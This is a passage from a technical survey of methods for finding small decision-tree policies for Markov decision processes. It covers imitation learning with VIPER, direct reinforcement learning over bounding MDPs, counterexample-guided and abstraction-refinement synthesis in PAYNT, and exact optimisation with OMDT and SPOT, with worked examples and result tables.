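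The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of imitation, since VIPER also splits greedily. Imitation also does not always do worse. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, VIPER's tree was clearly better than the one OMDT had found after two hours. VIPER also needs only a simulator, not the full model that OMDT requires.

Ties between optimal actions can also prevent imitation learning from finding the optimal tree. In a supplement to *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (2026), Kohler, Akrour and Preux used VIPER to imitate optimal policies for a four-cell grid, where a tree with one test is optimal. When the teacher broke ties by the order of the actions, it usually moved left in the goal cell, where every action is equally good. The policy then had three actions, which a tree with two leaves cannot represent, and VIPER often missed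 the optimal tree. VIPER almost always found it when the teacher broke ties at random.

### Making each test an action

The alternative is to train the tree for reward directly. Reinforcement learning usually improves a neural network in many small steps, but a tree does not change in small steps. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani et al., 2021) avoids this problem by changing the MDP. Each state in the new MDP consists of the original state and a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The actions are the original ones plus tests, such as "compare x with 1". A test leaves the original state unchanged, tightens one bound according to the result and incurs a small penalty ζ. An original action has its usual effect and resets all bounds.

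The four-cell grid shows how a policy for this larger MDP becomes a tree. The robot is in the top left cell, and the goal is at the bottom right. The initial bounds are 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 2. The policy picks the test x ≤ 1, which is true, so the upper bound on x drops to 1. The policy then moves the robot right, and the bounds reset. It tests x ≤ 1 again, which is now false, and moves the robot down. Each sequence of tests followed by a move is a path from the root to a leaf.

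This works only if the policy bases its choice on the bounds alone. If it also received the robot's position, it could choose actions without testing anything. With the position hidden, one can read off the tree by starting from the widest bounds and following both answers to every test. Any learning method can train the policy, and if the policy is a neural network, the tree reproduces its behaviour exactly. During training only, Topin and colleagues also use a second network that estimates future rewards from the full state.

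### Why direct training fails

Kohler and colleagues show that hiding the position turns the problem into a partially observable MDP, in which the policy receives only partial information about the state. Policies for such problems usually remember past observations, but a tree starts again at the root for every move. Training a tree in this way therefore means finding the best deterministic policy without memory, which is NP-hard even when the model is fully known.

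Learning algorithms face a further difficulty. Before the first test, all four cells of the grid look the same, so the value of an observation o is an average over the states s that may lie behind it:

V_σ(o) = Σ_s Pr_σ(s given o) · V_σ(s).

The probabilities depend on the policy σ. If the learner changes its action for one observation, the robot spends its time in different cells, which can change the values of all other observations. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that improves one estimate at a time, relies on this not happening. A robot on the goal also earns a point per step for any move, so a learner can assign a high value to "right" before any test, including in cells where it leads nowhere.

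Kohler and colleagues measured the effect on this grid, where they could calculate the value of every relevant tree. They chose 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, where the one-test tree is best, and trained each of six algorithms 100 times per value. Three of the six were "asymmetric" versions, which use the hidden state during training as Topin and colleagues do. None of the six found the best tree often. The most common result was a single leaf, which repeats one move forever. At ζ = 0.5, Q-learning returned a single leaf in nearly all of its 100 runs, although their formulas give that leaf a value of 49.8 and the best tree 73.9. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and the similar algorithm Sarsa did better than the plain versions.

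A second experiment varied what the policy could observe. Q-learning ran with 192 combinations of settings, ten times each, for a million steps per run. It found an optimal policy in about 50% of runs, both on the plain grid and on the enlarged MDP with the position visible. When the position was hidden, the rate fell to 3%. These rates average over good and bad settings. With the best settings, the asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the optimal tree in all ten runs, so the task is solvable, but finding those settings took a search through 768 combinations, which is too many for a four-cell grid.

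Kohler and colleagues also tested their explanation on a task in which the next state is random whatever the policy does, so the observations contain all the information that matters. The same kinds of algorithm reliably found the best tree. This supports the explanation, although the task is also easier because no action has later consequences.

The grid experiments differ from the original method in one respect, the discounting of tests. Topin and colleagues discount tests separately, with a factor close to 1, so a test lowers the return by little more than ζ. Kohler and colleagues discount tests and moves alike, and each test takes up a step in which the robot could have earned a point, so ζ has to be a reward in their grid instead of a penalty. At ζ = 0, the leaf "right", which never reaches the goal from two of the four cells, has a slightly higher value than the tree that always reaches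 it.

Kohler and colleagues' attempt to reproduce Topin and colleagues' cart-pole results does not have this handicap, because it uses no discounting. Trees were limited to a depth of 2, and the maximum score was 200. The best settings for direct training averaged 139 with one algorithm and 53 with another, over 20 runs each. Single runs reached 175 and 160, but many produced trees that repeat one action forever. A typical tree trained by imitation scored 185, and VIPER's best scored 200. Topin and colleagues had found the two approaches about equal. The reproduction is in the supplement, which may not have been peer reviewed. Kohler and colleagues also had to guess some details missing from the original paper, including how it limited the depth.

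They advise researchers to return to imitation, or to fix the shape of the tree in advance and learn only its tests and actions.

### Gradients through a tree of fixed shape

Even with a fixed shape, a tree is hard to train by gradients. Changing a test from x ≤ 4.2 to x ≤ 4.21 usually changes no action, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Some earlier methods trained trees with soft tests, which send a state partly left and partly right, then rounded them to hard tests. The rounded tree can act quite differently from the trained one. Vos and Verwer tried one such method on their benchmarks but left it out of the analysis because it did no better than random play.

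SYMPOL, which Sascha Marton and colleagues first posted in 2024 and published in 2025, avoids the rounding. It uses hard tests on single variables whenever the policy acts, and uses the slope of a soft test only to compute updates. The user therefore receives the same tree that collected rewards during training. According to Kohler and colleagues, Marton's group found that direct training often needs extra measures, such as changing the amount of data per update, to match imitation. The user also has to choose the tree's shape before training. A tree that is too small may not be able to represent a good policy, while one that is too large needs pruning afterwards.

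### The missing bound

None of these methods can tell how far its tree is from the best tree of the same size. Bastani and colleagues do prove a bound for a relative of VIPER:

V(student) ≥ V(teacher) − n · ε − c.

Here n is the number of steps in a run, ε is the smallest average weighted error with which any permitted student can copy the teacher on the collected data, and c is a small term. The bound compares the student with the teacher, and ε may be large if every permitted student is a small tree. The proof also needs a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so VIPER is a heuristic. Zhu and colleagues prove that a program is safe, but they do not bound how much better another program of that length could be. In the enlarged MDP of Topin and colleagues, an optimal policy would be the best tree for a given ζ, but reinforcement learning does not prove that the policy it finds is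 optimal. Gradient training can get stuck at a tree that no small change improves.

If the model is known and small enough, one can compute the value of the finished tree and compare it with the unrestricted optimum. On Frozenlake, VIPER's tree scores 81 percentage points below the optimum, but this gap alone doesn't show whether the method failed or eight leaves are too few. OMDT found a tree of the same depth that scores 55 points higher, so at least 55 points of the gap are due to VIPER rather than the size limit. The cause of the other 26 points is unknown, because the solver ran out of time before it could determine whether a better tree of depth 3 exists.

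## Counterexample-guided synthesis for Markov models, 2019 to 2025

To prove that a tree is the best of its size, a method has to account for every other tree of that size. There are finitely many, but usually too many to check one by one. Suppose a robot moves on a 10 × 10 grid and has four actions. There are 18 useful tests of the form x ≤ b or y ≤ b. A full tree of depth 2 has three tests and four leaves, so there are 18³ · 4⁴, or about 1.5 million, trees of depth 2, and about 40 trillion of depth 3.

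From 2019 on, researchers in Brno, Aachen and Nijmegen developed ways to rule out many candidates at once. They first worked on probabilistic programs, and this work later led to the decision-tree tool dtPAYNT.

### Sketches and holes

CEGIS, the loop that Zhu and colleagues used to train verified controllers, comes from ordinary programming. Solar-Lezama, one of the inventors of VIPER, introduced it with colleagues in 2006. A programmer writes a program with gaps and specifies what the finished program should do. A synthesiser fills the gaps, and a verifier looks for an input on which the result is wrong. If it finds one, the synthesiser then proposes only programs that handle that input correctly, so one failure can rule out many programs that the verifier has not checked.

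*Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches* (Češka, Hensel and colleagues, 2019) adapted the loop to Markov models, and a longer journal version followed in 2021. The input is a sketch, a model in PRISM's language with some parts left open. Each open part, or hole, has a finite list of options. Filling all the holes produces an ordinary Markov chain, whose value a model checker can compute. If the holes stand for a policy's decisions, each filling is a policy and the resulting chain is the one that policy induces.

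The user can also forbid combinations of options. In a model of an attacker infecting a computer network, such constraints cut the number of fillings from 600 billion to 6.8 million before the search began.

A small invented example shows how the search works. A robot drives to a loading dock, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 0.2. The robot takes one of four routes, crosses a yard and climbs a ramp. Route A has two slippery patches, routes B and C have one each, and route D has none. At each patch, the robot crashes with probability 0.15. It uses the same speed in the yard and on the ramp, although high speeds are dangerous in the yard and low speeds are dangerous on the ramp:

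| Speed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crash in the yard | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Probability of a crash on the ramp | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The sketch has two holes, route and speed, with four options each. That makes 16 fillings.

### Counterexamples made of many runs

Suppose the synthesiser proposes route A and speed 1. The robot then crashes with probability 1 − 0.85³ = 0.386, so the filling fails. No single run is enough to prove the failure, because every run that ends in a crash has probability below 0.2. The robot crashes at the first patch with probability 0.15, at the second with probability 0.85 · 0.15 = 0.1275, and on the ramp with probability 0.108.

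The two crashes on the route have a combined probability of 0.2775, which is above the limit. A counterexample for a Markov chain therefore consists of a set C of states and their transitions. To check it, keep the transitions of the states in C and send every other state to a harmless dead end. If the error is still too likely, C is a counterexample:

Pr(the chain restricted to C reaches the error) > λ, where λ is the limit.

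The dead ends can only lower the probability of an error, so the full chain must violate the limit too. A set of states can also cover infinitely many runs, which matters for chains with loops.

In the example, C contains the starting point and the two patches. Every filling that uses route A contains this same fragment, whatever the speed, so all of them fail. Češka and colleagues call the settings that the fragment depends on a conflict. Here the conflict is "route = A", and it removes four of the 16 fillings at once. In general, the number of fillings a conflict removes is the product of the numbers of options for the holes it leaves out. If this conflict had also included the speed, it would have removed only one filling.

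For a requirement such as "the robot reaches the dock with probability at least 0.8", the verifier looks for a set of states that makes the robot too likely to get stuck where it cannot reach the dock. A place with no route to the dock under one filling of the holes may have one under another, so the counterexample must also include the places where the robot gets stuck and any holes that affect them.

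The synthesiser is the SMT solver Z3. It represents each hole by an integer variable and keeps a formula that describes the remaining fillings. After the conflict above, the formula gains the condition "route ≠ A", and Z3 searches for a new solution. If none exists, no filling meets the specification. To find the best filling, the method tightens the limit each time it finds a better filling. When no solutions remain, the last filling found is optimal.

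### The cost of small conflicts

Smaller conflicts remove more fillings, so the 2019 verifier searched for the smallest one. This search is NP-hard because whether a hole is worth including depends on which others are already in the conflict.

A program that always found the smallest conflict could also find k mutual friends in a large group, which is the clique problem, a classic NP-hard problem. Suppose a model has one hole for each person in the group, and the chain picks a pair of friends at random and reaches the error through two states, one for each friend's hole. A pair then counts toward a conflict only if the conflict includes both friends' holes. Suppose also that it takes six pairs to exceed the limit. Four people form at most six pairs, so a conflict with four holes exists only if four people are all friends with each other.

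Češka and colleagues compared the loop with checking every filling in turn. They set limits that no filling could meet, so the search had to rule out every filling. The table gives each limit as a fraction of the lowest value any filling achieves.

| Sketch | Fillings | Average states per chain | Speed-up far from the optimum | Speed-up near the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 260,000 | 5,000 | 100 times (limit 0.7) | 23 times (limit 0.95) |
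| Network intrusion | 6.8 million | 500 | 2,200 times (limit 0.7) | 5 times (limit 0.9) |
| Robot on a grid | 1,800 | 100,000 | not reported | 3 times (limit 0.98) |

The last column is more relevant to finding optimal policies. To prove a filling optimal, the search has to rule out all fillings that are even slightly better, so it ends with a limit very close to the optimum. A short fragment of the chain rarely violates such a limit, so conflicts include more holes and remove fewer fillings.

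### Bounding all fillings with one MDP

*Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains* (Češka, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) starts from the whole family of fillings instead of a single one. All the chains can be combined into one MDP whose first action selects a filling, but this MDP is often too large because it contains a copy of every chain. The method therefore merges the copies, so that each state appears only once and the policy may choose, in each state, any option for the holes that matter there.

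This gives the policy too much freedom. In the example, it can use speed 1 in the yard and speed 4 on the ramp, which no filling allows. A policy is consistent if it uses only one option per hole, and every filling corresponds to a consistent policy. Because the consistent policies are a subset of all policies, the merged MDP gives safe bounds:

lowest value in the MDP ≤ value of any filling ≤ highest value in the MDP.

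A model checker computes both bounds with standard algorithms. If the aim is to keep the probability of an error at or below λ, there are four possible outcomes:

- The lower bound is above λ. Every filling fails, and the method discards the family.
- The upper bound is at most λ. Every filling succeeds.
- The bounds lie on either side of λ, but the policy with the lowest value is consistent. It then corresponds to a filling that succeeds.
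- The bounds lie on either side of λ and that policy is inconsistent. The method picks a hole for which the policy uses several options, divides those options between two smaller families, and treats each family in the same way.

Suppose the limit for the robot is 0.08 instead of 0.2. For the whole family, the lower bound is 0, because the policy can take route D and use the safest speed in each place, and the upper bound is 0.478. The limit lies between these bounds, so the method splits the speeds into {1, 2} and {3, 4}. With speeds 1 and 2, the best policy uses speed 1 in the yard and speed 2 on the ramp, and it still crashes with probability 0.10. The lower bound for speeds 3 and 4 is also 0.10. Both families fail, so the method has ruled out all 16 fillings by checking three MDPs. CEGIS would need to check seven chains, one for each of the routes A, B and C and one for each speed on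 route D.

This approach, called abstraction refinement, was up to a thousand times faster than checking the chains separately or solving the large combined MDP. Some of the families had millions of chains with thousands of states each. But abstraction refinement can be slower than checking every chain if the bounds only become conclusive for single fillings, because it then solves about twice as many MDPs as there are fillings, and each MDP may be much larger than a single chain.

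Češka and colleagues found abstraction refinement far faster than CEGIS on power management with a single objective and usually slower on the grid, although both programs were prototypes. They explain the difference with two extreme cases. In the first, a hole has 100 options and all of them lead to failure. CEGIS has to try each one, while abstraction refinement needs only a single MDP to establish that the choice doesn't matter. In the second, the option chosen for one hole determines which of the remaining holes has any effect. CEGIS fixes that option and gets a conflict with only two holes. Abstraction refinement considers many options together, which makes it harder to identify the irrelevant holes.

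### The hybrid method

*Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2021) used the bounds from the MDP to make the counterexamples smaller.

Take the original limit of 0.2 and the filling with route B and speed 1, which crashes with probability 0.2775. The patch on the route accounts for only 0.15, so an ordinary counterexample has to include the ramp. Its conflict then contains the speed and removes a single filling. But the MDP for speeds 1 and 2 has already shown that the robot crashes in the yard or on the ramp with probability at least 0.10. For both speeds, the total is therefore at least

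0.15 + 0.85 · 0.10 = 0.235,

and the counterexample can leave out the yard and the ramp. The conflict "route = B" now removes both fillings in this family.

A state s outside C now leads to the error with probability lb(s), the lower bound for s in the current family, and otherwise to the dead end, where the earlier definition always sent it. For the whole family of 16 fillings, the bound for the yard is 0, which doesn't help. The bounds become useful only after a split, so the two methods have to take turns. The program measures how many fillings each method removes per second and divides the time between them in proportion.

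Andriushchenko and colleagues also stopped looking for the smallest conflict. Their greedy procedure starts with an empty conflict and checks whether the bounds prove a violation. If they don't, it takes a reachable state that involves the fewest new holes, adds those holes, and checks again. It needs at most one check per hole. In the harder of two tests on a maze with 20 holes and a million fillings, the exact search took 2.6 seconds per counterexample, and its conflicts contained 24% of the holes on average. The greedy search took about 0.01 seconds, and its conflicts contained 63% of the holes without bounds and 46% with them. The whole synthesis took 6,069 seconds with the old CEGIS loop, 26 seconds with abstraction refinement and 9 seconds with the hybrid.

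The largest test was a version of Herman's protocol, in which computers in a ring flip coins until exactly one of them holds a token. The task was to choose how biased the coins should be and how each computer should use one bit of memory, so that the ring reaches this state quickly. Checking all 3.1 million candidates one by one would have taken over 27 hours. Abstraction refinement took 55 hours to find the best one, and the hybrid took 17 minutes. The hybrid took 5 minutes to find one within 5% of the optimum.

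The speed-up is about 200 times over abstraction refinement, but only about 100 times over simple enumeration. In the search for the optimum, the hybrid solved just three MDPs and checked 16,197 chains, so even a few bounds made the counterexamples much more effective. It was the fastest method in all ten smaller tests, though sometimes only slightly. On the harder power management problem, it took 76 seconds and abstraction refinement took 81.

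### PAYNT and controllers with limited memory

*PAYNT* (Andriushchenko, Češka et al., 2021) is a tool built on Storm that implements these methods. In 2022 the group extended it to partially observable MDPs. Good policies for these may need memory, so the extended tool searches for finite-state controllers. At each step, a controller with k memory nodes uses its current node and the latest observation to select an action and the next node.

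The sketch has a hole for each pair of memory node and observation, and each option for a hole is a pair of action and next node. With one memory node, the controller assigns an action to each observation. Like a small tree, such a controller is a small policy because it uses one decision for many states.

Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *An Oracle-Guided Approach to Constrained Policy Synthesis Under Uncertainty*, brought program sketches and controllers into one framework based on what they call a coloured MDP. Each action has a colour that records the hole settings the action requires, and a consistent policy never combines colours that contradict each other. The same search works for any problem that fits this form.

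The 2025 paper also improved the choice of the hole to split. For each hole h on which the current policy is inconsistent, PAYNT computes a score:

score(h) = Σ_s visits(s) · (highest outcome in s − lowest outcome in s).

Here visits(s) is the expected number of times the policy enters s, and the outcomes are the values the MDP predicts for the conflicting options of h. A hole gets a high score if its options lead to very different values in states the policy visits often. On one maze problem, this rule and some other optimisations cut the time from 3,028 seconds to less than one second.

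The table shows how the methods compare in the 2025 version. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes.

| Problem | Candidates | States in the MDP | Counterexamples only | Abstraction only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 16,000 | 1,752 | 757 s | 110 s | 138 s |
| Grid, four memory nodes | 65,000 | 2,405 | 22 s | 64 s | 22 s |
| Herman's protocol | 3.1 million | 18,753 | timeout | 61 s | 18 s |
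| Two robots meeting | 10⁸ | 9,216 | timeout | 532 s | 640 s |
| Maze, three memory nodes | 7.9 · 10²⁵ | 424 | timeout | 37 s | 38 s |
| Refuelling, two memory nodes | 1.1 · 10⁴¹ | 877 | timeout | 104 s | under 1 s |

Difficulty depends less on the number of candidates than on how soon the bounds or conflicts rule out large groups of them. PAYNT handled 10⁴¹ refuelling controllers in under a second but needed around two minutes for 16,000 power managers. Synthesis using counterexamples alone reached the time limit on most problems. Small conflicts removed much of each family, but the conflicts for the remaining fillings were large. Abstraction refinement finished on every problem in the comparison, and *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (2026) still describes it as the state of the art for computing reachability on coloured MDPs.

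Accepting a slightly suboptimal candidate can save a lot of time. On a larger power management problem with 43 million candidates, PAYNT took 6.5 hours to find the best one, but only 7 minutes to find one whose power consumption is within 0.2% of the optimum.

Some of the controllers were both smaller and better than those from specialised tools. In one standard problem, two robots have to push boxes together without communicating. PAYNT found a pair of controllers with two memory nodes each and a value of 224.7, while the specialised tool InfJESP returned controllers with 85 and 89 nodes and a value of 219.2. The node counts are only roughly comparable, because the tools use different types of controller. On another problem, DecTiger, good controllers need a lot of memory, and PAYNT did much worse, with a value of −2.28 against 8.22.

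### When the groups of states are unknown

For controllers, the model determines which states must share a decision. If two states look the same to the robot, a controller with one memory node has to take the same action in both. These groups of identical-looking states are known before the search starts, and each group gets one hole.

The states in a leaf of a decision tree share an action too, but the search also has to find the tests that determine which states those are. On the 10 × 10 grid, suppose a policy goes right where x = 3 and up where x = 4. A tree with the single test x ≤ b can represent both choices if b = 3. For every other b from 0 to 8, the two columns fall into the same leaf, so the tree cannot represent both. Whether two action choices are compatible therefore depends on the choice of test.

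This weakens both kinds of reasoning. A tree of depth 2 has seven holes, three for the tests and four for the actions. The action in a single state depends on three of them: the test at the root, the test below it and the action in the leaf. If a counterexample includes states from all four leaves, its conflict contains all seven holes and removes only one tree out of 1.5 million. The first merged MDP also gives a loose bound. As long as all tests are open, some tree can produce any given action in any given state, so the merged MDP allows everything that the original one allows, and its bound is the value of the best policy of any size. To get a tighter bound, the search has to start fixing the tests, which dtPAYNT does with a refinement loop designed for trees.

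## Exact optimisation of tree policies, 2023 to 2025

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, published by Vos and Verwer two years before dtPAYNT, introduced OMDT, a method that could prove for some small MDPs that a tree was the best of its depth. OMDT represents the tree and the MDP in one set of equations and uses a general-purpose optimiser to solve them.

### Counting the trees

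The earlier tree counts for the 10 × 10 grid follow a general formula. With m possible tests for each inner node and a actions for each leaf, the number of ways to label a full tree of depth k is

N(k) = m^(2^k − 1) · a^(2^k).

For m = 10 and a = 4, this gives 256,000 trees of depth 2 and about 6.6 · 10¹¹ of depth 3. A program that evaluates 1,000 trees per second would take about four minutes for depth 2 and about 21 years for depth 3. Each extra level squares the number of trees and multiplies it by m, because a tree of depth k + 1 consists of a test at the root and two trees of depth k.

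Different labellings can represent the same policy. For example, a test has no effect if both leaves below it have the same action. The 4 × 4 version of Frozenlake has six useful tests and four actions, which gives 1.8 · 10¹⁰ trees of depth 3. Its 16 cells and four actions give only 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 · 10⁹, policies, so some of these trees must represent the same policy. Vos and Verwer give the same count of trees, rounded to 10¹⁰, although their printed formula swaps the bases and exponents.

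### Why a fast algorithm is unlikely

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that finding the best tree is NP-hard, even when the tree's shape is fixed. They start from exact cover by 3-sets, an NP-complete problem. An instance consists of a set U with n = 3q elements and a list of three-element subsets of U. The question is whether some of these subsets together contain every element exactly once.

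The MDP built from U is a chain with one state for each of the n elements, then three extra states, then the goal. In each of the n + 3 states before the goal, exactly one action leads to the next state, and this action is different for each state. All other actions lead to a dead end. A tree therefore needs a separate leaf for each of these states. The question is whether a tree can reach the goal with probability above 0.5, so choosing at random does not help, because a random choice is right with probability 1/(n + 3).

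The tree can test two kinds of variable. Each subset in the list has a variable that is 1 in the subset's three states and 0 elsewhere, and each state has a variable that is 1 only in that state. The depth limit is q + 2.

The path through the tree on which every variable tested is 0 starts with 3q + 3 states and can end with at most one, so its q + 2 tests must remove at least 3q + 2 states. A subset test removes at most three states and a single-state test removes one, so the path needs at least q subset tests. No subset contains an extra state, and at least two of the three extra states must be removed, so the path also needs two single-state tests. That leaves exactly q subset tests, which together must remove 3q states. They can do this only if no two of the subsets overlap, in which case they form an exact cover. Conversely, any exact cover gives a tree of this depth, because each subset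 test splits off three states and leaves at least two levels for separating them.

In an example with six elements and the subsets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the chain has nine states and the depth limit is 4. Tests for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} leave three states on the path, which two more tests separate. Tests for {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} leave four states, two of which end up in the same leaf.

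This MDP is deterministic and only one policy reaches the goal, so the difficulty lies entirely in fitting the tests into the allowed depth. The proof also needs a depth that grows with the problem. At a fixed depth of 3, there are m⁷ · a⁸ trees, so even checking them all takes polynomial time, although this is impractical with m = 100. The theorem does not rule out fast methods for shallow trees.

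### One program for the tree and the MDP

OMDT is a mixed-integer linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints and in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The usual linear program for an MDP has one variable per state, the state's value. It contains nothing that stands for the chosen action, which makes it hard to require that the actions come from a tree. Vos and Verwer therefore use the dual program, which has a variable x(s, α) for every state and action. It measures how often the policy takes action α in state s, where an occurrence at time t counts as γ^t. The program is

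maximise Σ_s Σ_α x(s, α) · R(s, α),

subject to x(s, α) ≥ 0 and, for every state s,

Σ_α x(s, α) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ_s′ Σ_α P(s′, α, s) · x(s′, α).

Here p₀(s) is the probability that the process starts in s. The constraint means the process leaves s as often as it starts or arrives there.

In a small invented example, a robot starts in the west room of a two-room building. "Left" takes it to the west room and "right" to the east room, and it stays put if it is already there. It earns a point whenever it changes rooms, and γ is 0.9. The best policy changes rooms at every step and earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. For this policy, the constraints give x(west, right) = 5.26 and x(east, left) = 4.74. A tree with a single leaf assigns the same action to both rooms, so always choosing "right" earns one point in total and always choosing "left" earns none.

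To exclude policies that do not fit the tree, OMDT adds variables that can only be 0 or 1:

- b(n, τ) is 1 if inner node n uses test τ.
- d(s, n) is 1 if state s goes right at node n, and 0 if it goes left.
- c(ℓ, α) is 1 if leaf ℓ names action α.
- π(s, α) is 1 if the policy takes action α in state s.

Each inner node has one test, each leaf has one action, and the policy takes one action in each state. The sums Σ_τ b(n, τ), Σ_α c(ℓ, α) and Σ_α π(s, α) are therefore all 1. Which side of a test a state falls on is known beforehand, so side(s, τ) is a constant, and

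d(s, n) = Σ_τ side(s, τ) · b(n, τ).

Two more constraints connect the tree to the frequencies. For a leaf ℓ at depth k, let agree(s, ℓ) be the number of nodes above ℓ at which state s turns towards ℓ. Then, for every state, leaf and action,

agree(s, ℓ) + c(ℓ, α) − k ≤ π(s, α).

If s turns towards ℓ at all k nodes and the leaf names α, the left side is 1 and the policy has to take α. In every other case, the left side is at most 0 and the constraint has no effect. The last constraint is

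x(s, α) ≤ M · π(s, α), with M = 1/(1 − γ).

The big-M constraint sets the frequency of every action the tree does not choose to 0. It does not restrict the chosen action, because all the frequencies add up to M = 1/(1 − γ). All of Vos and Verwer's experiments use γ = 0.99, so M is 100.

The solver, Gurobi, uses branch and bound. It first lets the 0–1 variables take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program whose optimal value is an upper bound on the value of any tree. Then it picks a variable with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and solves both. It drops a branch if the bound there is no better than the value of the best tree found so far. Once no branch has a better bound, the best tree found is optimal. If time runs out first, Gurobi returns the best tree found and an upper bound on the optimal value.

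In the two-room example with a single leaf, the first bound is useless because it equals the score of the best unrestricted policy, 10 points. The solver can make the leaf 0.526 "right" and 0.474 "left", which with M = 10 allows exactly that policy's frequencies of 5.26 and 4.74. One branching step then lowers the bound to 1. Vos and Verwer avoid using constraints with M to route states through the tree, and they report much tighter bounds than those of an earlier formulation that did use them for this.

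### What a depth limit costs

Vos and Verwer tested OMDT on 13 MDPs with a two-hour limit. The equations for the 4 × 4 lake have 328 variables, and those for tic-tac-toe have 61,239. The table gives normalised values for some of the MDPs and, in the last column, the time the solver took to prove that its depth-3 tree was optimal.

| MDP | States | OMDT, depth 2 | OMDT, depth 3 | OMDT, depth 4 | VIPER, depth 3 | Time to proof |
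|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozenlake 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2 s |
| Frozenlake 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 98 s |
| 3D navigation | 125 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 315 s |
| XOR | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 50 s |
| Frozenlake 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.19 | over 2 hours |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.80 | over 2 hours |

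At depth 3, the solver proved optimality on seven of the 13 MDPs, so for these seven the gap between an imitated tree and the best tree of the same depth can be measured exactly. VIPER's trees match the best value to two decimals on three of them and fall short by 0.02, 0.12, 0.29 and 0.66 on the other four. Vos and Verwer count 11 wins for OMDT over all 13 MDPs, but that count includes these three ties.

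The largest of the four gaps is on XOR, a task with 200 random points in a square. The right action is the same in diagonally opposite quarters and different in neighbouring ones. Any single test leaves both actions about equally common on each side, so a greedy learner's impurity measure gives the useful first split about the same score as the useless ones. A search that considers tests together can find three that solve the task perfectly.

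The proofs also show how much value is lost by limiting depth. On the 4 × 4 lake, no tree of depth 3 scores above 0.96, so no algorithm can recover the remaining 0.04 at that depth. In eight of the 13 MDPs, the depth-3 tree came close to the unrestricted optimum, with values between 0.92 and 1.00. In one of these, a shop can order up to 100 items a day, and a tree with a single test on the stock level and one order size on each side scores 0.99. The loss does not always shrink gradually as depth increases. In 3D navigation, where a robot crosses a cube of 125 cells, the value jumps from 0.06 at depth 2 to 1.00 at depth 3. The depth-3 tree has seven inner nodes, while dtControl used 68 to copy an optimal policy.

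None of these eight MDPs has more than 533 states, so the finding may not carry over to larger models. OMDT also slows down quickly as trees get deeper. On the 8 × 8 lake, the proof took 2 seconds at depth 1, 9 at depth 2, 98 at depth 3 and 3,134 at depth 4. On tic-tac-toe, the value fell from 0.61 at depth 2 to 0.43 at depth 3 because the solver ran out of time, even though a tree of depth 3 can do anything that a tree of depth 2 can. The published program also requires every action to be available in every state. On larger models, dtPAYNT later found much better trees.

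### Holding the values fixed

OMDT has variables for every state, and the flow constraints connect each state to its neighbours. The solver may have to branch on any of the 0–1 variables, so a larger model means a larger search even if the tree stays small. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, break this connection by working in rounds. Each round starts with an old tree and computes the value V_old(s) of every state under it. For every state and action, it then computes

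Q(s, α) = R(s, α) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s, α, s′) · V_old(s′),

the reward for taking α once and following the old tree afterwards. The new tree T is the one that maximises

Σ_s w(s) · Q(s, T(s)),

where T(s) is the action it takes in s and w(s) is a weight. In theory, w(s) is the discounted number of visits to s under the old tree, but in the main experiments all weights are 1.

With V_old fixed, the states are linked only by having to share a tree, as in an ordinary classification problem. SPOT therefore branches only on the variables that describe the tree, and their number does not depend on the number of states. To bound a set of trees from above, SPOT finds the highest value each state could contribute under any tree in the set, then adds these maxima. For example, if the root test is x ≤ 1 and the leaves on the left can still be assigned "up" or "right", a state with x = 0 can contribute at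 most the larger of Q(s, up) and Q(s, right). The sum is an upper bound because the same tree must be used for all states and may not reach every maximum. The maxima are independent, so different processors can compute them in parallel. Once every leaf that a state can still reach has the same action, the state's contribution is fixed for the rest of that branch.

The best tree in a round is not necessarily the best tree for the MDP. In the two-room example, if the old leaf is "left", the robot scores only when it starts in the east room, so V_old is 0 in the west and 1 in the east. With equal weights, the new leaf "right" gets 1.9 + 0.9 = 2.8 and "left" gets 0 + 1 = 1, so SPOT switches to "right". In the next round the two rooms have swapped roles, so "left" gets 2.8 and SPOT switches back, and it would alternate this way forever. SPOT keeps the best tree from all rounds, which is optimal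 in this example, but the procedure does not prove that it is optimal.

Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT converges to the optimum if a tree of the given size can represent an optimal policy. The proof also assumes that the tree can represent every improved policy along the way. A small tree often cannot represent any optimal policy. In the experiments, each round re-optimises only about half of the tree's parameters, chosen at random, and stops after five minutes. SPOT is therefore a heuristic that uses an exact solver inside each round.

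The experiments cover nine MDPs with up to 7,958 states. OMDT and SPOT each had a one-hour time limit, and a third variant started SPOT from the tree OMDT found after five minutes. The table shows normalised values at depth 3.

| MDP | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT, started from OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administrator 2 | 256 | 0.774 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| Tiger and antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
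| csma, small | 1,038 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0029 |
| FireWire | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
| Wireless network | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| csma, large | 7,958 | −0.0116 | −0.0117 | 0.0001 |

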